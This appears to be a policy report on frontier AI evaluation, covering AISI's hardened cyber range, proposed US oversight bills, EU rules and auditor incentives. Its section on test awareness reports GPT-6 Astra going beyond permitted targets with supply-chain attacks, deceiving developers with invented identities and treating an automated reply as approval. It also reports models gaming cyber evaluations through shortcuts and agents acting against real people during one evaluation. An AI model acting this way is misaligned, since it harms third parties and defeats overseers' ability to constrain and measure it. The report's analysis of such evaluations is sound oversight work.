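AISI expected ranges without defences to become so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the best models, so it spent five months building a harder one called Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The simulated company does sensitive research and has separate systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. It encrypts or signs internal traffic and runs software that detects attacks. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy contains no deliberate weakness. To succeed, a model has to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research network.

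AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat its hardened cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

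Several features of the test made success easier than it would be in a real company. Nobody was watching the network, and AISI had turned off a Windows password-protection feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that the models had begun "from a position of assumed compromise".

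Other features made the test harder, or left room for the models to do better. AISI said that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. The NCSC's Peter Haigh thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. The comparison between models is more reliable than any estimate of real-world success, because all three attempted the same range.

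The test provides less evidence about what the public can do with these models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the cyber safeguards were off and that the results don't describe the models with safeguards on. OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-6 Astra reached the "critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety rules. At that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from attacking well-protected systems with the model. The developer and the government agreed that the model was highly capable, so the case for release depended mainly on whether the safeguards would hold, which Zero Energy did not test.

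AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, OpenAI launched it in mid-November, and AISI published its results on December 1, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Four days were enough because the range already existed and the model was fast. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures. AISI's own review missed the router error even with five months of preparation.

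### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. This is a particular problem for alignment evaluations, which depend on the model acting as it normally would. In September 2026, AISI published the results of an alignment evaluation it had run on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. The model had to carry out a security test with a defined set of permitted targets. AISI wanted to find out whether the model would go beyond those targets with a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people install. AISI ran the evaluation in a simulation, with the cyber classifiers switched off.

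GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how Astra invented identities to deceive software developers. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were within bounds, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

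AISI named the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which lowers sensitivity, or take risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt, which raises the false-alarm rate. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would attack real software. The increase from one model to the next is still a good reason to require close monitoring when GPT-6 Astra works as an agent. AISI said such monitoring might be necessary in addition to OpenAI's standard safeguards.

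Evaluators could make the test harder to recognise by making it more realistic, but that can be dangerous. In July, AISI gave agents open internet access during a cyber evaluation to bring conditions closer to those of a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that some agents acted against real people and organisations. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the technical paper's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts. None of the actions succeeded, and AISI could not establish how far the model in the most serious case understood that its targets were real. AISI disabled internet access for all its Zero Energy runs, which protected outsiders but made the test less like a real attack.

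Isolating a model doesn't guarantee that it won't recognize a test. In April, AISI placed an agent in an isolated environment and found that it could still name the institute and reconstruct part of the institute's research history. Developers face the same difficulty in their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and cites the model's awareness of evaluations as one reason for caution.

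### What outsiders can check

A legislator or journalist can find out how many tests an evaluator ran, how long the report was and whether it arrived on time. Skill in elicitation is much harder to see. If CAISI had stopped after its first look at ChatGPT Agent, it could have filed a report that listed two real flaws but wrongly called them harmless. Someone who read only that report would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

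The choice of cases is also hard to judge from outside. Irregular, a private company that tests AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra a set of attacks to attempt on current commercial software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large improvements on the easy, medium and hard tasks but no success on any task in the top category, "elite". The model succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy. An evaluator could emphasise the Zero Energy result to alarm an overseer, or the "elite" result to reassure one, without saying anything false.

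Outsiders also can't easily check whether evaluators disclose reasons to doubt their own results. AISI disclosed the router error even though it weakened AISI's most striking result of the year. Few readers could have discovered the error if AISI had left it out. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. When a model reaches the goal by an unintended shortcut, its score may exaggerate its skill, and the evaluator has to study what the model did to find out. The median Zero Energy run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, far too much for a person to read closely in the days before a release. AISI has published a tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine.

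If others judge an agency by what they can count, it has some reason to concentrate on the countable parts of its job. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They recommend a non-profit body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. A second evaluator could also repeat part of an assessment without seeing the first evaluator's results.

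The paper recommends that procedures be standard, automated and reproducible where possible, but it also recommends that auditors be free to choose their methods. These aims partly conflict. Outsiders can check a fixed procedure more easily, but developers can also prepare their models for it.

### CAISI's capacity

Sexton, who works for the think tank Third Way and supports mandatory testing, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, rather than the $10 million the Associated Press had reported. He calls the agency understaffed but gives no headcount. He wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year, a figure he takes from an early draft of the Great American AI Act and from another think tank, the America First Policy Institute.

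The budget looks small relative to the number of new models. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between the spring and mid-November of 2026. If each of the five developers with CAISI agreements released four models a year, $15 million would provide $750,000 per model, and $100 million would provide $5 million, even if the agency did nothing else.

Running the models would use very little of that money. At the median price, AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000. The larger expense is skilled staff, who design the tests, draw out the models' abilities, interpret the results and replace tests that have become too easy. In one AISI set, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even under the token limit, so those tasks can no longer show how much better a newer model is.

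CAISI could save effort by testing only major releases in depth, but the second Mythos Preview result suggests that ignoring smaller updates is risky. It can also share work with other governments. In July, CAISI and AISI assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found them weaker than those of the leading closed American models. Joint work avoids duplication, but two agencies that use the same tests will tend to miss the same problems.

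### Making developers of unsafe models stay away

A regulator with an imperfect test may be able to set terms that discourage developers from submitting unsafe models. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out when this is possible. In their mathematical model, the regulator can observe how an AI model performs on a sample of cases but can't inspect the model's inner workings. A developer pays a fee, C, to enter the market and then chooses a licence. The licence determines how much the developer can earn after each possible test result, up to a maximum of R.

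The terms have to satisfy two conditions. "Obedience" means that a developer whose model breaks the rules can't expect to earn more than C from any licence, so it has no reason to enter. "Feasibility" means that a developer whose model complies can find at least one licence from which it expects to earn more than C. If both hold, every compliant developer enters and every non-compliant one stays out. The paper calls this the "perfect market outcome".

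Suppose that, in the worked example, a licence lets a developer earn $10 billion if its model passes the test and nothing if the test flags it. A dangerous model passes 20% of the time, so its developer expects to earn $2 billion. A safe model passes 90% of the time, so its developer expects to earn $9 billion. Any fee of at least $2 billion but less than $9 billion will deter the dangerous model's developer but not the safe model's.

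A less rigorous test leaves the regulator less room for error in setting the fee. If the test flagged 50% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, the fee would have to be at least $5 billion and less than $6 billion. In general, the width of the range of workable fees is R multiplied by the difference between the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, so no fee will work if the two rates are equal.

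Singh and colleagues prove that suitable licences exist only if the set of non-compliant results is closed, a technical condition, and convex, which means that a random mixture of two non-compliant models must also be non-compliant. Real rules usually cover more than one danger, and a checklist of requirements often fails this second condition. Suppose the law requires a service to refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests about hacking and more than 90% of those about biology. One model refuses 100% of the hacking requests but only 85% of the biology requests, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a developer that sends each request to one of the two at random will refuse 92.5% of both kinds and pass without improving either model. A user who kept repeating a dangerous request would soon reach the weaker model for that subject.

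If the regulator forbade every result that such a mixture might produce, it would also have to reject an honest developer whose single model refused 92.5% of both kinds of request, because the test results would look the same. An evaluator with access to the company's internal systems could tell the mixture from the single model, which supports Brundage and colleagues' case for going beyond the public interface.

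Singh and colleagues tested their method on rules about fairness and models' reliance on misleading patterns in data, but did not apply it to weapons or cyberattacks. Their basic result assumes that each developer knows how likely its model is to pass. A developer that wrongly believed its dangerous model would pass would pay the fee and enter, so the overseer would still need to act on the test result.

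## Choices in designing the mandate

By December 2026, members of Congress, two developers and a think tank had proposed at least seven plans for federal oversight of frontier models. The plans differ on who should test a model, how long its developer must wait and who can stop the release. For most of these choices, a stricter rule holds back more of the dangerous models but also more of the safe ones.

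### The federal plans

Of the seven, the American AI Security Act most resembles drug approval. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, and the NSA would review each covered model before release.

Under two related proposals, the government would license "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), private bodies that assess how well a developer manages catastrophic risk. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which also covers jobs, research and cybersecurity. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a much shorter bill on frontier models alone, which had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring.

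OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed rules for their own industry. OpenAI published its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on June 2, the day the president signed Executive Order 14409, which includes a voluntary framework. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a copy of that blueprint annotated with Khan's criticism. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published it under the same title, so readers may mistake the proposal itself for the institute's work.

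Anthropic published a framework eight days after OpenAI's. Khan describes it as modeled on aviation regulation, with the government able to block or reverse a release that failed its tests. The draft bill that Anthropic later shared with Congress is more cautious. It would leave the decision to a federal judge and bar every agency except the Commerce Department from acting, according to Baker Botts.

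The remaining plans are the Third Way proposal in Sexton's memo and the Senate draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating. Nobody had published the draft's text when Stan described it in September, based on Reuters' reporting. The table also includes the EU's rules, which are already law.

| Plan | Who assesses the model | What must happen before release | Who can stop a release | If the assessment is late |
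|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (House bill, November 2026) | NSA | A review of 30 days, with a possible 30 more | NSA, since release generally depends on carrying out its recommendations | The developer may release |
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June 2026) | Private assessors licensed by CAISI | The developer publishes a report, on release day at the latest | The sponsors' summary gives nobody a specific power to block | Release does not wait for the assessor |
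| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | Licensed private assessors, for very large developers | The developer publishes a report, on release day at the latest | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Release does not wait for the assessor |
| Senate draft (reported September 2026) | In dispute | Developers design their models to prevent catastrophic risks | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | Not reported |
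| Anthropic's draft bill (November 2026) | The developer and registered outside evaluators | The developer tests for serious risks | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The developer needs no permission |
| Third Way's proposal (August 2026) | CAISI or licensed private assessors | An independent judgement that the model is safe | The vetting body, since a model that fails may not go on release | No deadline proposed |
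| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | CAISI | An evaluation within a statutory deadline | Nobody | The developer may release without penalty |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer assesses the risks and reports to the Commission | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Release does not wait for the Commission |

The plans use similar vocabulary but differ in what they require before release. The American AI Security Act and Third Way's proposal make release depend on an outside judgement about the particular model. Most of the others let the developer release first and give the government, at most, a way to intervene. Sexton criticises both of Obernolte and Trahan's texts because neither requires anyone to decide before release whether to block the model.

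Members of Congress have proposed requiring approval before. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a defunct bill summarised by AGORA, would have created a federal safety review office and prohibited the release of risky models. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for a federal testing programme that, according to the U.S. Senate text, would give Congress evidence on which to base later regulation. A stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed.

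### Which models, and which dangers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The duties increase with the developer's size. Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. Only a "very large" developer must hire an IVO to judge whether its precautions are good enough. To count as very large, a company must have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

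Computing power and revenue are easy to check, but neither measures danger directly. A start-up that spent $20 billion on a model before earning any revenue would not need an IVO, or even a safety framework. As training methods improve, developers also need less computing power to reach a given capability. The bill directs the official who reviews the thresholds to consider such advances, but allows that official only to raise the thresholds. If developers could cheaply train models with a dangerous capability, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

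A threshold set too low wastes effort. In the earlier illustration, testing could improve the release decision only if at least about 0.3% of the models were dangerous. Reviewing a group with a smaller share of dangerous models would delay their release without benefit and take staff away from models whose safety is in doubt. A threshold based on capability, like the classified benchmark in the executive order, would track danger more closely, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law covers it.

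The plans also differ on which dangers to test for. According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act would have NSA reviewers look for capabilities useful in serious cyberattacks or in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The FRONTIER Act also covers nuclear weapons, models that evade control and models that commit acts such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's list includes progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development.

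If the law lists only a few dangers to test for, a model that is dangerous in some other way could pass, but a longer list obliges evaluators to test for things they can't yet measure well. Khan points out that loss of control and recursive self-improvement have no accepted measure, so nobody would know how often tests for them were wrong. The law could require developers to investigate and report on those dangers, and let the government block a release only over dangers that have better tests.

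### Who tests, and what they can see

Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Khan also doubts that the United States needs a new industry of assessors. She compares the idea with FedRAMP, the federal programme in which accredited private companies check the security of cloud services. That arrangement helps when officials have too many products to examine. With about five frontier developers, the government could do the work itself, perhaps sooner and more independently, although the work would grow as developers released more versions.

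Sexton sees drawbacks in both government and private evaluation. A government agency can use classified information more easily, but it may take far longer to evaluate a model than developers take to produce a new one, and a president could misuse its power over releases. Private assessors could be quicker and more independent of the White House, but the developers pay them, and they could end up approving models without proper scrutiny. The main risk with private assessors is therefore that they miss or excuse a danger, while the main risk with an agency is that it delays safe models, though it may also miss dangers if it has too few staff. The Great American AI Act draft aims to both strengthen the agency and license private assessors. It authorises $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and lets the agency pay experts more than the normal federal scale, according to the Office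 of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Who controls the test methods may matter as much as who runs the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers, academics and security agencies on ways to measure recursive self-improvement. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but warns that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. She recommends that CAISI keep the final say over the content of its methods, publish them and have outsiders validate them. If the industry effectively chose the tests, a government evaluation could give official backing to a standard that is too lenient.

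The House plans call for fairly broad access. The NSA would receive the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could ask for unredacted records, systems and interviews with staff. The developer could impose security rules to protect trade secrets, but the IVO's report would have to describe any important limit on its access. Readers could then tell whether the IVO had reached a clean result without seeing important evidence. Wider access makes evaluators less likely to miss a danger, but it also increases the risk of a leak.

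### When time runs out

The American AI Security Act gives the NSA 30 days to evaluate a model, extendable once by another 30. If the government doesn't finish in time, the developer may release the model. Lawyers call this deemed approval, because the law treats the government's silence as consent. OpenAI's blueprint contains a similar rule but doesn't specify the number of days. That rule would apply even if CAISI was late because it lacked staff or hardware.

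Without deemed approval, an agency could block a model by doing nothing, and the developer would have no decision to challenge. A fixed date also lets the company plan. The drawback is that models can be released without a completed evaluation when evaluators are busiest. Khan thinks the soundness of OpenAI's design depends on this rule and on whether CAISI has enough money to meet its deadlines. She suggests either funding the agency to match its workload or allowing a limited extension when it runs late.

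In the earlier illustration, an untested model is worth $2 billion to the public on average, and a tested one $7.26 billion. If the review is unfinished at the deadline but needs only one more month, that month would cost about $0.7 billion, leaving aside the delay so far, and add $5.26 billion. Releasing the model at once would therefore give up roughly $4.5 billion. If the government could never finish the review, releasing the model would be better than holding it forever, which is worth nothing.

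The late models are probably more dangerous than the rest, since evaluators spend longer on a model when the early results worry them. That last comparison assumes they are no more dangerous. If 4% of the late models were dangerous instead of 2%, releasing one without a completed test would cause an average net loss of $6 billion. A better rule might make the extension depend on the evaluators' findings so far and require a written reason that a court could review.

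Under US drug law from 1938 to 1962, a new drug application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted, a form of deemed approval. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the period. Congress then replaced the rule with a requirement that the FDA approve each application. An AI law with a review deadline would likewise have to define a complete submission. Developers could gain by handing over material slowly if the clock started before they had submitted everything, but evaluators could extend the review indefinitely if they alone decided what was complete.

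### Burden of proof and the power to block

The burden of proof determines whether a model is released when the evidence is unclear, as it will be for many flagged models. The flagged model in the illustration has a 14% chance of being dangerous. It would go on sale if the government had to prove that it was probably dangerous, but it would stay off the market if the developer had to prove that the chance was below the break-even point of 2.5%.

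Placing the burden of proof on the developer therefore suits rare but very large harms, provided the standard is realistic. A model that passes the test in the illustration still has a 0.45% chance of being dangerous. If the law demanded proof of a chance below 0.1%, no model could qualify, and the public would lose about $8.2 billion for each blocked model that had passed the test.

The FRONTIER Act would put the burden on the government to justify restricting a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go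 to the federal courts in Washington.

IVOs would apply a different standard from the Secretary's. They would judge whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. The flagged model in the illustration would fail, with $56 billion in expected harm and $10 billion in benefits. But the Secretary could issue an order only if the risk was also "present or impending". A model might therefore fail the IVO's assessment and remain on sale while the developer considered the recommended corrections.

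Anthropic's draft and the Senate draft both involve the courts, but at different stages. Under Anthropic's, Commerce has to persuade a judge before it can act, so even a dangerous model stays available in the meantime. Under the Senate draft as reported, the government blocks the model and the company has to sue, so even a safe model would presumably stay off the market unless the court intervened.

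OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI no power to block a release. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded, and would remain liable for severe harm. Khan considers this workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, which liability cannot undo. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation has suggested an intermediate penalty. Companies would have to pass a review to be eligible for government contracts, the Miami Herald reports. That could influence a developer with large federal sales but would have little effect on one that sold mainly to the public.

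A power to block also needs adequate penalties. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine is up to $1 million per violation per day. The model in the illustration produces $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, so a developer that collected most of this could treat the fine as a cost of business. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction. Ignoring an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. For a single violation, that is still less than the model produces in a day, but wilfully ignoring the order would also be a crime.

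### Updates and new models

Developers change their models often, so a mandate has to specify which changes require another review. The American AI Security Act would require one after a "substantial modification". The FRONTIER Act defines the same term as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new risk assessment. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and letting users train the model further for their own purposes.

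None of these examples describes a model that its developer has simply made more capable through further training. Regulators might treat the result as a new model, and the bill gives them 180 days to write detailed criteria. If those criteria were too narrow, they could miss a change like the one in Mythos Preview, whose newer version completed a simulated attack that no earlier model had managed.

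A broad definition also has drawbacks. If every update needed a 30-day review, a developer that made monthly improvements would spend the whole year under review. It might then combine small safety fixes into fewer releases, leaving known faults in place for longer. OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds for re-evaluation but doesn't propose any. Regulators could run a short set of automated tests on every update and reserve the full review for those with a marked rise in capability, though the short tests would miss any dangers they didn't measure.

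### What the public learns

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model. The developer could remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but would have to justify each removal and give the government the full text. IVOs would send their reports to the developer and the government at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to soften a finding before officials saw it.

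Khan's criticism of OpenAI's blueprint shows why such details are needed. Under the blueprint, the developer would write the safety framework and the report, and decide what to withhold. The annual audit would check whether the developer had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan recommends a standard list of contents, a confidential full copy for the regulator and someone to settle disputes about redactions. The FRONTIER Act provides for the confidential copy.

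With too little disclosure, outsiders can't catch a careless evaluation, and dangerous models are more likely to be released. But a detailed account of a successful attack may help someone repeat it, and developers can train their models on published test questions. Publishing the methods, error rates and main results while keeping the questions secret would avoid much of this problem.

### Starting dates and state law

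A federal mandate may replace state rules before its evaluators are ready. For three years, the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws that specifically regulate AI development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that "development" covers everything a developer does before deployment. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, such as the disclosure and independent verification of catastrophic risk.

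The FRONTIER Act's assessment requirement might not take effect until at least 18 months after the bill became law, even if officials met their deadline. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a very large developer would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. Khan warns of a gap in which the state rules have gone and the federal ones don't yet work. Congress could avoid it by keeping each state duty in force until the federal replacement began, but developers would have to follow two sets of rules in the meantime.

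### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

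The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how a developer can comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements. The code's safety chapter names four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and commits to go ahead only if the model meets them. It generally has to use independent outside evaluators too, with exceptions such as when it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

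Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. A company that the office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 working days later, provided it promptly sends an interim version. Officials do not have to approve the report, or even read it, before the model goes on sale. Companies can therefore release safe models without waiting for the office, but the office may discover a danger only after people have begun using the model.

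The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access to the model, including the source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can demand safety measures based on its own evaluation only if it has a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, which is easier to establish than a likelihood of harm. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

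The EU combines a duty to test with a power to intervene. That power is broader than the FRONTIER Act's because the risk need not be imminent. Neither power could recall a model once the developer had published its weights.

### One model under two bills

Suppose a very large developer finishes a model called Heron and wants to release it on March 1. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer gives the NSA access that day and waits. By March 31, the NSA has finished its hacking tests but not its biology tests, so it takes the 30-day extension. In late April, Heron gives expert help with a dangerous step in 2 of 10 trial runs, and the evaluators want to find out whether the safeguards would stop an ordinary user from getting the same help.

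If the NSA finishes on April 29 and recommends a stronger filter, the developer will generally have to install it before release. If the NSA is still working when April 30 ends, the developer may release Heron without the filter, even though the evidence of danger is nearly the same in both cases. An evaluator who understood this might send an early recommendation based on weak evidence to have something binding in place before the deadline.

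Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes its report and releases Heron on March 1. Its IVO last reported in January and has to report only once every six months, so the release doesn't wait for its next report. On March 20, the IVO concludes that Heron poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It refers the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, as the bill requires, and the Secretary issues a provisional order on March 25, by which time the public has had access to Heron for 24 days.

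The provisional order expires on May 9. If the Secretary has not made a final written finding by then, the developer can make Heron available again, so delay favours the developer under this bill too. If the Secretary makes the finding on May 9, the final order lasts until August 7. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer of a safe model would not have had to wait 60 days, and the government can act on evidence that appears after release. But the Act would have protected the public less if someone had used Heron to cause harm in March.

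### How well drug approval fits AI

The strongest versions of a mandate resemble the FDA's power over new drugs. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether that approach would work for frontier models. It defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. Under this system, companies test more thoroughly because the regulator's standard is higher than their own, and the regulator can insist on good methods because companies need its consent. Companies that expect to submit more products also have a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

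They argue that this works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, usually a particular molecule, and the company responsible for it, can observe when a company is developing or testing something, and knows most of what could go wrong. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and a trial with many patients lets them estimate how often it occurs.

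Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. Adapting a model may change its risks, so the regulator can't easily say which product it has approved. An unreleased model can also be dangerous, because someone might steal the weights, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused. Most importantly, regulators can't reliably estimate the probability of many harms from AI and may not have imagined some of them. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the financial stress tests used before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

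Enforcement is difficult even for established regulators. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. AI developers disclose much less than drug companies or banks, and a developer might move its work to a country with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the main obstacles are weak enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

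They do not rule out approval. The FDA began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale, gained the power to review drugs before sale in the 1930s, and could demand proof of effectiveness from 1962. Regulators could learn in a similar way from lighter rules for AI. They also doubt that national rules must lead to a race to the bottom, since European drug regulators, which used to be more lenient, moved towards the American standard.

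Supporters of approval can reply that AI may not allow decades of learning. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge this, noting that a severe catastrophe could be hard to recover from. Sexton argues that the United States already vets medicines, cars and nuclear technology, and that the realistic alternative to a formal process is improvised intervention by the White House. He accepts that a finding of safety is a judgement and not a scientific fact, so he wants decisions to be temporary and reversible where possible, and evaluations to continue after release.

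Some of the conditions have also become easier to meet since 2024. A regulator overseeing about five developers could plausibly know each of them well. In cybersecurity, evaluators can run the same attack many times and compare models, as AISI did with Zero Energy. These scores are only an indirect measure of harm. The FDA also uses indirect measures, such as tumour growth, when waiting to count deaths would take too long, but medical researchers can check many of them against what later happens to patients. Nobody has comparable data linking a model's test scores to real-world damage.

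Requiring government approval before release is easiest to defend for dangers that evaluators can test repeatedly and for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a model that is highly capable at hacking. It is harder to defend for loss of control, because a veto would rest on tests of unknown accuracy. For that danger, regulators could instead require disclosure and access to models, and have the power to intervene after release. This would let them learn without holding back every model in doubt, but it would offer less protection if the first serious failure was irreversible.

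## How pay, appointment, blame and deadlines affect evaluators

A mandate can specify the tests, the deadline and the power to block a release, but the people who carry out the assessment have their own incomes, careers and reputations to consider. Researchers and official investigators have examined how such interests affect similar work in pollution control, aviation and drug approval. The pollution study provides the strongest evidence because it was a randomised experiment.

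### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who measures its pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify any auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

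In practice, factories could look for an auditor who would give them a cheap and favourable report. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, which for most plants was less than a proper audit would cost, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the system produced unreliable information.

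The researchers worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement. Their sample contained 473 plants, and they chose half at random for a package of four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the organisers had assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which was high enough to cover honest work and a modest profit.
- An independent team repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
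- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the independent team's.

Among the plants that kept the old system, 29% of audits falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the terms they worked under and not from better auditors.

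The factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants risked the most from an honest report. If the regulator had ignored the audits, making them more truthful would probably have done little to reduce pollution.

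Every plant in the treatment group received all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own, but that evidence comes from comparing the two years, not from random assignment. A government that copied only the cheapest part of the package might not get the same result.

### Applying the experiment to AI

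Several plans for AI resemble the system that failed in Gujarat. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would hire its own independent verification organization, and the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to choose their own external auditors. A developer that found one assessor too strict could hire another next time.

A mandate could instead have CAISI assign the assessors and pay them from a levy on developers. If each assessment cost $5 million and there were 20 major releases a year, the levy would have to raise $100 million annually. Repeating a fifth of the assessments would add $20 million. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on a model.

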